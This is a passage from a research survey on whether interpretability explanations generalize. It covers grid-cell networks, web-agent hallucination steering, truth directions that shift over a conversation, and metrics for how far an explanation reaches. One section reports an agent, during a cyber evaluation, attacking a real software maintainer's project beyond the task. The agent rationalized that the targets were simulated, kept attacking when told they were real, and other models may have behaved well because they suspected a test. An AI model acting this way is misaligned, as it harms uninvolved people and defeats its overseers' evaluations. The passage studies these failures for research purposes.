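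The units in Banino's earlier network had no higher grid scores than smoothed random noise, so even the most grid-like units could have arisen by chance.

The two sides therefore agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests. One of Sorscher's three architectures develops grids without doing path integration, and most of Schaeffer's networks do path integration without developing grids, so path integration is neither necessary nor sufficient for them. The general claim that learning to track one's position produces grid cells has failed, and the dispute is now about the conditions under which grids appear.

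One disagreement is over how reliably the conditions produce grids. According to the theory, grids should form within a certain range of settings for a related formula, the "difference of Gaussians". Schaeffer and colleagues searched this range closely, and one of 1,086 runs matched the grid scores of networks trained with the difference of softmaxes. Two runs with the same settings but different training seeds did not. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching those scores by accident, at least one of 1,086 runs would do so about 66% of the time.

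Sorscher and colleagues replied to this criticism in 2022. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher and colleagues took the criticism as an accusation of hidden fine-tuning and argued that the theory already accounted for Schaeffer and colleagues' results. They also said that grids are robust to the width of the bump, and showed this for widths from 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues had varied the width from 8 to 20 cm and seen grids disappear. When they repeated this with networks of 4,096 units, the size used in the reply, the grids were still highly sensitive to the width.

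The reply also came with code that produced square grids from plain Gaussian bumps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the grids depended on a high rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and on particular choices of learning rate and optimizer. Changing any of these removed the grids without harming the network's ability to track position. They wrote that they had objected to researchers picking unlikely outputs that lead to grids and then presenting the grids as a natural result of path integration, never to the networks needing tuning.

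The other disagreement is over whether the conditions are plausible. The output units are meant to represent place cells, real neurons that respond to particular locations. But place cells differ in how large an area they respond to, and many respond to several areas. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units this kind of variety, the networks located the animal just as well but had no grid cells. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), from the same group, concludes that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

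A reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a 2026 survey of grid cell theories, describes two ways to use models of grid cells. If the biological constraints are known, a model that develops grid cells on a task supports the idea that they serve that task. If the task is known, the model can show which constraints produce grid cells. The reviewer notes that critics fault Sorscher and others for trying to do both at once. Someone who adjusts the constraints until grid cells appear can't also count their appearance as evidence for the task.

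This dispute also includes something close to a direct replication. Several of the earlier papers described their output formula as a difference of Gaussians of equal height, but their code used a difference of softmaxes. Networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained with the described formula didn't form grids, while networks trained with the formula in the code did, so repeating the finding required the code. Sorscher's group later released more code, but it was written for an outdated software library, and FieteLab had to rebuild it in *Sorscher 2022 Reproduction* before testing it further.

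### What the failures share

In both cases, researchers saw a striking pattern and then chose an explanation that fit it. The tunnel was bright, and good Breakout players aim at tunnels. The units looked like grid cells, which were already thought to help with navigation. As in CoinRun, an explanation's fit with a pattern researchers had already seen was only weak evidence for it. The evidence also came from narrow conditions, such as one agent playing ordinary games or networks with one special kind of output.

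The two cases differ in how easily the explanations could be proved wrong. Most of the saliency claims predicted nothing that anyone had checked. Sorscher's theory made predictions, and one of them held up, since no grids formed outside the range it identified. Most networks inside the range also lacked grids, which shows that the theory is incomplete. The claim about the Enduro agent's celebration doesn't allow even that conclusion. An older family of hand-designed grid-cell models did better. These models predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship to each other in new environments and behavioral states, and later experiments confirmed it.

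These failures are separate from the well-known instability of reinforcement-learning scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how results depend on the starting point and the training settings, and how a small implementation choice can decide whether an algorithm learns at all. Here, most of the 11,000 networks performed well, including the two runs that lacked their sibling's grids, so a researcher who compared only scores would have found nothing wrong.

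An agent can also keep the same behavior while its reward falls, as with the CoinRun agents that kept going right. Unstable scores still complicate a retest, since a retrained agent may lack a feature only because it plays worse. This may have happened with the submarine detector in Seaquest.

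## Do findings about language-model agents carry over to other prompts and tasks?

An explanation of a language-model agent has to hold under changes that hardly exist in CoinRun, such as different wording, a new layout for the same information or a longer history. A game-playing policy turns an image into probabilities for a few fixed actions, whereas a language-model agent reads and writes text. At each step, the agent's prompt contains an instruction, a description of the current situation and a record of earlier steps. The model replies with a command for a tool such as a web browser. A program runs the command and puts the result into the next prompt, so the input keeps growing. People can also give the same network a new task just by rewriting the prompt.

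### Web agents that choose elements that don't exist

Aghzal and colleagues studied in detail one failure of such agents, choosing actions that aren't available. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, carry out tasks on live websites. Each prompt gave the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions, with an instruction in capital letters to choose only from that list. When the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked a "Shop" link. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions were hallucinated, meaning that they weren't on the list.

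The missing elements usually had names like "Search", "Explore" or "Find". This suggests that the model first selects a strategy and then names the element the strategy needs, whether or not the page has one. The researchers found some support for this by applying the model's output stage to its intermediate layers. The last seven of the 28 layers converged on text from the page in valid cases and on generic labels such as "Search" in hallucinated ones (at one layer, often the Chinese word for "search").

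To find out how early the model's action is determined, Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the next action would be hallucinated. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.80 on 356 test actions. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hallucinated action higher than a randomly chosen valid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

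They conclude that the activations may encode the decision before the model starts writing. But the probe could instead be detecting pages where the model is likely to go wrong, such as pages without a search box, which would give a good AUC even if the model decided later.

To test whether this direction affects behavior, the researchers turned the probe's weights w into a steering vector

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

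where σ holds the standard deviation of each activation in the training data, and the minus sign makes v point toward valid actions. Steering worked best at layer 17, at the point where the model starts to write which page element it wants:

| Strength α | Hallucinated actions corrected | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% |
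| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Steering with α = 40 would reduce the number of hallucinated actions per 1,000 from 326 to about 95. But an action counts as "corrected" if it is on the list, even if it is useless for the task. Steering at the end of the prompt was much weaker, correcting at best 41.5% of hallucinated actions and breaking 10.8% of valid ones. The strongest causal evidence therefore comes from a later point than the early prediction.

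### The same actions in a different format

The original prompts listed the actions in JSON, a data format. Aghzal and colleagues rewrote the list as numbered lines of text and told the model to reply in that style, but kept the tasks and page-element identifiers the same. The old probes became substantially worse at predicting hallucinations. The old steering vector, at its best strength, corrected 58.1% of hallucinations, down from 85.4%, and still broke 7.0% of valid actions.

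The researchers infer that the direction is entangled with the format of the list. That seems right, though the direction can't represent only the format, because it kept about two thirds of its effect in the new one. The size of the loss is uncertain. The reported percentages are consistent with 35 corrections out of 41 hallucinated actions in the old format and 18 out of 31 in the new one. With samples that small, the true gap could plausibly be between about 7 and 48 percentage points. The old format's 85.4% was also the highest rate among 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, so some decline was likely in any new test.

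If a CoinRun agent lost its coin detector, the loss would presumably carry over to every level. Here, even a new list style weakens the direction, but someone who had seen only the JSON version might have reported it as a "hallucination direction" and expected it to work for any web agent built on this model.

### Why the search for a circuit failed

A steering vector can correct a behavior without revealing which parts of the network produce it. To find those parts, the researchers first tried to extend a 2025 finding by ZhongXiang Sun and colleagues, who studied language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Sun's group reduced hallucinations in these models by strengthening attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and weakening certain feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

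This hardly worked in the web agent. The best of several dozen combinations tripled the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of three feed-forward layers. It corrected 8.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones, which amounts to about 13 fewer hallucinations per 1,000 actions.

Altering a single component could cause failures, but they differed from the ones the model produces naturally. When Aghzal and colleagues amplified one feed-forward layer tenfold, the model replaced a valid identifier with a meaningless string of letters and zeros. Its natural hallucinations are well-formed phrases such as "Search make, model, or keyword". Both count as hallucinations under the study's definition, so a researcher who measured only the hallucination rate could have mistaken a component that garbles text for the source of the natural hallucinations.

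The researchers had somewhat more success tracing the failure to part of the prompt. They took cases where the model had written "Search" and added random noise to its internal representation of one part of the prompt at a time. Noise on the action list lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 for noise on the task description. The list clearly matters, but it's unclear which of its properties does. In simpler studies, such as one where a model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", researchers can next replace the tower with the Colosseum and check whether the answer becomes "Rome". They don't know of a comparable replacement for a list of page elements.

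The model's reliance on the list also varies within an episode. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element, and it could then recover the name from its history even when the list was corrupted. "Copies the element from the list" can therefore correctly explain one step but not the next.

Activation patching requires matched pairs of runs, which the researchers tried to create by deleting the valid action the model had chosen. The model then hallucinated in only 38% of cases and otherwise chose another action from the list. One step later, it chose the same action in the original and altered runs 28% of the time, and the word overlap between their pages was only about 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the runs this different, swapping activations between them was of little use.

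Aghzal and colleagues argue that circuit methods assume a small set of components and positions is responsible for a behavior, and that this set stays the same from case to case. Their results are good evidence that these methods struggle with this agent, but weaker evidence that the agent has no compact circuit for choosing elements, since nobody knows what a successful search for one would look like in such a setting. The researchers call for benchmarks in which the cause of an agent's failure is known.

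A sparse autoencoder did no better. The researchers used a ready-made one with 131,072 features, trained on text. The ten features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mostly promoted words with no apparent connection to the problem. One explanation is that ordinary text contains too few examples of an agent choosing tools or following a plan for the autoencoder to learn features for these activities. The paper cites studies by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) and Vitória Barin Pacela and colleagues (2026) in which sparse autoencoders also performed worse on data unlike their training data. But in the web experiment, the researchers tested only one autoencoder at one layer and judged its features by the words they promote, which may be a poor way to recognize a feature for planning. Training an autoencoder on records of agents at work would test the proposed explanation.

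Aghzal and colleagues leave open whether web agents, coding agents and agents that control a body share circuits. They argue from published descriptions of failures, not from an experiment, that all three present similar difficulties because an early mistake can shape everything that follows. If a web agent and a coding agent run on the same language model, they contain the same circuits, and researchers need to find out whether both agents use a given circuit. If they run on different models, a circuit found in one may not exist in the other, which is the problem of universality again.

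### Directions that reverse during a conversation

What a direction means can also change as the history grows, without an abrupt change by an experimenter such as a new list format. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using a direction that separates true from false answers. Earlier studies had found such directions in several language models, and some researchers hope to use them as lie detectors.

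They worked mainly with Gemma 3, an open model from Google, in its 27-billion-parameter version. They presented yes/no questions together with each possible answer and trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations whether the answer was true. If φ(q, a) is the classifier's score for answer a to question q, the margin is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where a⁺ is the true answer, a⁻ is the false one, and the sum runs over all questions. If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are the other way round, it subtracts 3, so a negative margin means that false answers look truer than true ones.

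In their first test, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges the margin was negative, even for basic science questions. The researchers suspected that the direction represented which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. The two are the same in ordinary conversations, so the training questions could not separate them, just as ordinary CoinRun levels can't separate the coin from the right-hand end.

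To fix this, they retrained the classifier with opposite-day versions of the questions included, which gave a direction that separated true from false answers in both the ordinary and opposite-day versions. Then they inserted two other conversations before the questions. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin between true and false answers stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation.

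The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the share it answered correctly:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

(What counts as correct on consciousness is debatable, which is one reason for including the chakras.)

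For general facts, a direction fitted on short prompts, with one deliberate variation, also worked in long, strange conversations that were not used to fit it. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to use such directions. The direction failed, however, on topics where the conversation had changed what the model would answer, and a lie detector would be most useful on those topics.

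Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing. The reversal occurred whether Gemma had written its own side of the conversation or the researchers had inserted a script from another source. When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. There was much less change when the model had only written a science-fiction story on request. The effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. The researchers reproduced only the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, a model from another family, because it didn't answer the subtler questions reliably even without a conversation.

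The same paper also tested contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labeled answers. This method usually did better than chance when there was no conversation, but worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation. Unlike the direction found with labels, it was also unreliable on general questions.

Steering had similar problems, since adding a vector at some points in a conversation had the opposite effect on the model's answers from adding it at others. Anyone who tests a steering vector at the start of an agent's task would therefore need to test it again later. The maze agent's cheese vector failed more harmlessly, because it had no effect in the wrong maze.

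These results are limited evidence about deception because the model was playing a role, not hiding anything. A model that deceives a user while keeping track of the truth might still represent that truth in the usual direction. The researchers studied few conversations, and they read the activations after the model had received an answer, so they couldn't check whether the direction influences what the model says. None of the conversations involved an agent using tools. An agent's history, like a conversation, contains the model's own earlier replies, which gives some reason to expect similar changes. But a log of web pages may not draw a model into a role as strongly as a discussion of its inner life.

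### Did the model attack because it took its target for a simulation?

Explanations of language-model agents often refer to what the model believed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one such explanation after a serious incident in July 2026. It had been evaluating the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the agent also had access to the real internet. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the agent tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI reports that no real harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations.

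In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". This suggested that it attacked because it believed they were part of the simulation. If so, it should stop once it has good evidence that the target is real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this prediction by replaying the scenario. When an agent's history gets too long, its software replaces the history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the evaluation and that the agent was on the real internet. Then they either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. During the replay, another program simulated the responses to the agent's commands,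 so nothing reached the internet.

It took about four edits, on average, for the model to answer more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But the attack rate stayed the same, and even with all 16 edits the model continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The added instruction stopped most of the attacks, and it would have made no difference if the model had ignored the summary. So the model was evidently using the summary, but information that the target was real didn't have the effect that the explanation predicts.

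This result therefore counts against the simple explanation that a mistaken belief caused the attack and that correcting it would have prevented the attack. It doesn't completely refute that explanation, because the replay really was a simulation. A model that noticed this could have continued the attack for the reason the explanation gives, while answering the direct questions according to the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of these experiments because it too often recognized that it was in a simulation.

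The researchers favor a different explanation, motivated reasoning, in which the model's pursuit of the task leads it to conclude that the target is simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument for the maintainer being simulated and saw none for the maintainer being real, although ordinary confusion should produce some errors in both directions.

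Motivated reasoning can't explain every attack, however, because only 11–57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any reasoning about harm. The explanation also needs its own test, which could give the agent an equally easy way to finish the task without attacking anyone. Most of the invalid arguments should then disappear if they came from motivated reasoning, but remain if they came from ordinary confusion.

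The gap between answers and actions appeared in other models too. Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models that the researchers tested often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. This finding depends partly on the question, because the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. In CoinRun, the critic's value for the end wall poorly predicted where the actor would go. Similarly, a language model's answer to a question about its situation may not describe what guides its actions during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have generalized better to direct questions than to such tasks, although they couldn't check this without details of the training.

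The good behavior that Anthropic saw in its pre-release checks also did not carry over. After separate incidents in which its models broke into real systems, Anthropic acknowledged that those checks had shown no sign of misalignment this severe.

### When models suspect a test

Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, the seventh model in the replay, produced no attacks to analyze. One explanation is better training. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had declined across its successive models, and hypothesizes that changes to the training environments were responsible. But Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that Opus 5.5's reasoning more often included the possibility that its alignment was being evaluated, and that models whose reasoning includes this generally don't attack. They think this may account for part of the improvement.

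If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, its good behavior is weak evidence of what it will do when it doesn't. The two explanations of Opus 5.5's behavior differ on this point, so telling them apart requires a test that the model mistakes for real work.

Bad behavior is also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is in a simulation, because a model that attacks a target it correctly calls simulated might not attack a real one. Even so, AISI's researchers recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment. In July, Mythos 5 called its target simulated when the target was a real person, and some models mention being in a simulation even during ordinary use.

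## How can the reach of an explanation be measured?

Explanations usually hold only partly in a new setting. The web agent's steering vector kept about two thirds of its effect when the list format changed, and the regression for the maze agent predicted 82.4% of outcomes in new mazes. These numbers are hard to compare because they measure different things against different baselines.

For explanations that predict actions, a common scale is possible. First choose a distribution of situations, such as the decision squares of random mazes. The agreement A is the probability that the explanation predicts the action the agent takes in a situation from that distribution. The baseline B is the agreement of a guess that doesn't use the explanation, such as always naming the agent's most common action. Then

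skill = (A − B) / (1 − B)

An explanation's skill is the share of the baseline's errors that the explanation removes. Skill is 1 for an explanation that is always right, 0 for one that matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse.

In an invented example, an explanation agrees with the agent 95% of the time in training levels, where the baseline is 50%. Its skill is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. In changed levels it agrees 60% of the time and the baseline is 55%, so its skill falls to 0.05/0.45, or 0.11. The explanation has lost nearly all its skill, even though it still agrees with the agent more often than not. The maze regression predicts outcomes instead of single actions, but it removed 38% of errors, which is a skill of 0.38 in the same sense.

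A skill score means little without the distribution and baseline used to compute it. In the corridors of a maze, for example, almost any explanation agrees with the agent. If an agent always goes right, a baseline that guesses "right" always agrees with it and the formula divides by zero, so one needs another baseline, such as a coin flip. Agreement is also limited if the agent picks actions at random from its probabilities. If it takes its most likely action 80% of the time in every situation, no explanation that names a single action can exceed 80% agreement, and 0.8 should replace the 1 in the formula.

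### Levels where explanations disagree

In the corridor example, "go right" and "seek the coin" predict different actions in only 1% of levels. If the agent always goes right, "go right" predicts its actions correctly 100% of the time and "seek the coin" 99% of the time. Relative to random guessing, which is correct half the time, their skill scores are 1.00 and 0.98. If we test only the levels where the explanations disagree, the scores are 1 and −1.

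More generally, if two explanations disagree on a share d of levels, the difference in their agreement is

A₁ − A₂ = d(a₁ − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are their agreements on just those levels. All the other levels cancel out. They can still show that both explanations are wrong, but they can't help us choose between the two. Suppose each explanation gives a probability of 90% to the direction it predicts. A level where they disagree then changes the odds between them by a factor of nine, and three such levels with the same result change the odds by a factor of 729.

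Researchers should also write the predictions down before the test. With 20 changed levels and two possible actions in each, an explanation unrelated to the agent has about a 2% chance of correctly predicting the agent's action in at least 15 levels, which is a skill of 0.5 or more over a coin flip. But someone who tries 50 such explanations after seeing the results has about a 65% chance of finding at least one that does this well. A vague explanation causes the same problem, because researchers can reinterpret it to fit the results. Turner avoided this with the maze networks by recording a prediction, before the test, of how many of them the cheese vector would work in.

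### Scoring rules extracted from an agent

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) explains an agent by recording its actions and using a program to search for a short set of logical rules that reproduces them. In a simulated warehouse where two agents deliver requested shelves, one rule is that the agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one square to the north.

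The rules are scored by their activation rate. For each action, this is how often the rules select the action when the agent takes it. If the agent loads a shelf 50 times and the rules select "load" in 40 of those cases, the rate is 80%.

The agents trained in a small warehouse where two of the 32 shelves were requested at any time. During training, the overall activation rate rose from around 8% to almost 30%. Veronese and colleagues then applied the final rules to records from other warehouses, some with one requested shelf at a time and some with 80 shelves. The rates generally fell, especially in the larger warehouses, but the rate for loading stayed fairly high. Movements are harder to capture in rules than loading, which has one unambiguous effect, because an agent can replace a right turn with three left turns.

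In another game, two agents guard a landmark against a third. The rates changed less when the landmarks were closer together or farther apart than in training, and the researchers conclude that these rules generalize quite well.

However, the activation rate doesn't penalize rules for selecting actions that the agent doesn't take. A rule that always selects "load" would score 100% for loading in every warehouse, although the search for rules discourages such rules. The activation rate also has no baseline. A random guess among the warehouse agent's four actions would be right 25% of the time, which makes a rate of almost 30% look weak, but this comparison is only rough because the rules can select several actions or none.

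Another of the paper's tests partly makes up for this. The researchers scrambled one kind of fact at a time and recalculated the rate. In the warehouse, the rate fell considerably when they scrambled what the agent carried or where the requested shelves were. In the guarding game, scrambling had only a slight effect. Veronese and colleagues take this to mean that all the facts in that game are equally important, but it could also mean that much of the rate doesn't depend on the details of the situation. If so, a stable rate across versions of the game is weak evidence that the rules generalize.

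*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) also extracts rules, but from agents that control simulated machines such as a pendulum or a swimming robot. Each rule covers a region of situations and calculates the action there with a linear formula. Six language models graded the rules from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, including one about transferability. To get a 5 on that question, an explanation must help a reader reason both about agents that behave somewhat differently and about variations in the environment. It gets a 3 if it helps with only one of these, and a 1 if it overfits to the given agent and environment. For the pendulum, ORCAID's rules averaged 3.7 and an ordinary decision tree averaged 1.8.

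The graders read a description of the task and the two sets of rules, but nobody changed the environment to test whether the rules still predicted the agent's actions. A high grade therefore means that an explanation has clear implications for a changed environment, though these may be false. "Seeks coins" would probably get a good grade for CoinRun, because it clearly implies what the agent should do when the coin moves. The grades may also reflect length, since the pendulum's decision tree had more than 200 lines and ORCAID needed only four short rules. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that the grades may depend on the prompt and the language models, and leave a comparison with human judgments to later work.

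An experiment they ran for another purpose is more informative about reach. The swimming robot's task is symmetric, so they mirrored the conditions of a rule and made the agent follow the mirrored rule. In all nine runs, at least one mirrored rule significantly increased the agent's return, by up to 2.5%. Following the mirrored rule would have changed nothing if the agent had already been acting that way, so the original rule describes the agent in one region but not in its mirror image, although it would be good advice in both.

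### Simplified models outside the training data

A simplified model can agree with the original almost perfectly on the training data but much less outside it. One of the models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* was a small Transformer that learned to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. Its second layer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers reduced the vectors it uses for this search to four dimensions. On bracket patterns from training, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right.

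A similar gap appeared in models trained to complete Java code. When the next characters belonged to a word used earlier, a model with one attention head simplified agreed with the original on 75% of predictions in Java and as few as 61% in other programming languages. The gap was smaller for spaces, keywords and other predictions that depend mostly on nearby text.

A likely reason is that such simplifications keep whatever varies most in the training data. In the bracket model, this included whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which is often enough for familiar patterns but too coarse for some new ones. Another simplification, which made the layer attend to only one bracket at a time, matched the original well on new patterns but not on deeper nesting, where it did better than the original. An explanation can therefore pass one test outside the training data and fail another.

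A follow-up experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) supports this reason. The researchers took a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one, and kept only the directions along which its activations varied most. With two directions, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. On a skill scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy, the two-direction network scores 1 on the easy feature and 0 on the hard one.

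### Many circuits for one behavior

An explanation can score perfectly without being the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

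Starting from a candidate algorithm didn't single out one explanation either. Researchers took two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for places in the network where changing an intermediate value had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms matched the network, in 159 places in total. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but adding more than about four operations didn't reduce it further.

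Some of these circuits may differ by only a connection or two, so the totals probably overstate the number of substantially different explanations. Still, choosing the smallest circuit left more than one explanation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models may not have this problem to the same degree, but argue that someone would have to show why it should disappear.

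One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique, because any explanation that lets people predict or control a network is enough if that is their goal. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute in which critics objected that a method for locating algorithms might activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. The method's defenders answered in part that the resulting explanations still allowed prediction and control. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

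This reply works as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions wherever people intend to use them. Where the predictions differ, researchers can sometimes choose new environments to separate the rivals. For example, "seeks coins" and "goes right" made different predictions after the coin moved. Finding new environments is harder for XOR, which has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so researchers would have to intervene inside the network.

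Others want stricter standards, which might require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including a causal reason for each part it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues consider both approaches promising but don't show that either would rule out all but one explanation.

In language models, whether one circuit describes a whole task depends on the size of the circuit's components, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Circuits made of large components, such as whole layers, are consistent, since mostly the same components recur from one example of a task to the next. But they aren't specific, because circuits for different tasks share many of these components. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example. A circuit of large components could therefore look like an explanation of one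 task when tested only on that task, even though it consists partly of components that the model uses for almost everything.

### Do two networks share an explanation?

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an explanation without first stating that explanation. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it solves the task. Then they check whether the network's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's. If both networks solve the task the same way, the two results should be about equally likely.

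They repeat this n times in both directions and count the number of times, s, that a network's own variant was at least as close. The score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

With n = 10, there are 20 comparisons. The score is 1 if the network's own variant is closer in 10 of them, 0.2 if it is closer in 18, and 0 if it is closer in all 20.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They designed six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting algorithms, and averaged only 0.01 between that group and the two counting algorithms.

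They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on sentences where John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model has to name Mary as the recipient. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A few pairs from different families scored higher, and it isn't clear why.

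Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could interpret a small model and apply the interpretation to a large one that scores as equivalent. This would save less work than it seems to, because researchers must know which components are outside the circuit to make the variants. In this experiment, earlier researchers had already found the circuits of both models. The score also depends on the inputs, as other similarity scores between networks do, so two models might match on these sentences but solve less familiar ones differently.

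The score also needs a baseline. In a comparison of how GPT-2 predicts the next word or symbol in ordinary text with how it identifies parts of speech, the score was already 0.48 for all predictions together. Only a clearly higher score, such as the one for punctuation that ends a sentence, suggests that a particular kind of prediction has more in common with identifying parts of speech than predictions generally do.

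### A search procedure that transfers

In *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026), what carries over to new behaviors is the method of finding circuits. Khadka trained a reinforcement-learning agent to find circuits in the smallest GPT-2 model by removing connections between its components. The score for a circuit is

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, and KL_cut is the same measure with every connection cut. This has the same form as skill, with the fully cut model as the baseline.

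Khadka trained the agent on 12 behaviors, four variants of each of three basic types, then froze it and applied it to seven new behaviors. For choosing the right pronoun, the agent found a circuit with 628 connections and a score of 0.997, which included all seven components that earlier researchers had identified. For a simple logical inference, it kept 1,175 connections and scored only 0.826. Random circuits of the same size scored about 0 in every case.

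The agent still had to find a separate circuit for each behavior, which took about 2,500 runs of GPT-2. Before that, another method had narrowed the roughly 32,000 connections to 3,000 candidates for each behavior. ACDC, an existing method that starts from scratch every time, needed more runs but found smaller circuits for nine of the ten behaviors compared. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a reusable way of removing connections, but it doesn't test whether a circuit for one behavior explains another.

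Khadka's score could also measure the reach of a single circuit. Researchers would find the circuit on one wording of a task, keep it fixed, and calculate f on other wordings. Each training behavior already has four variants, so these would be an easy place to start.
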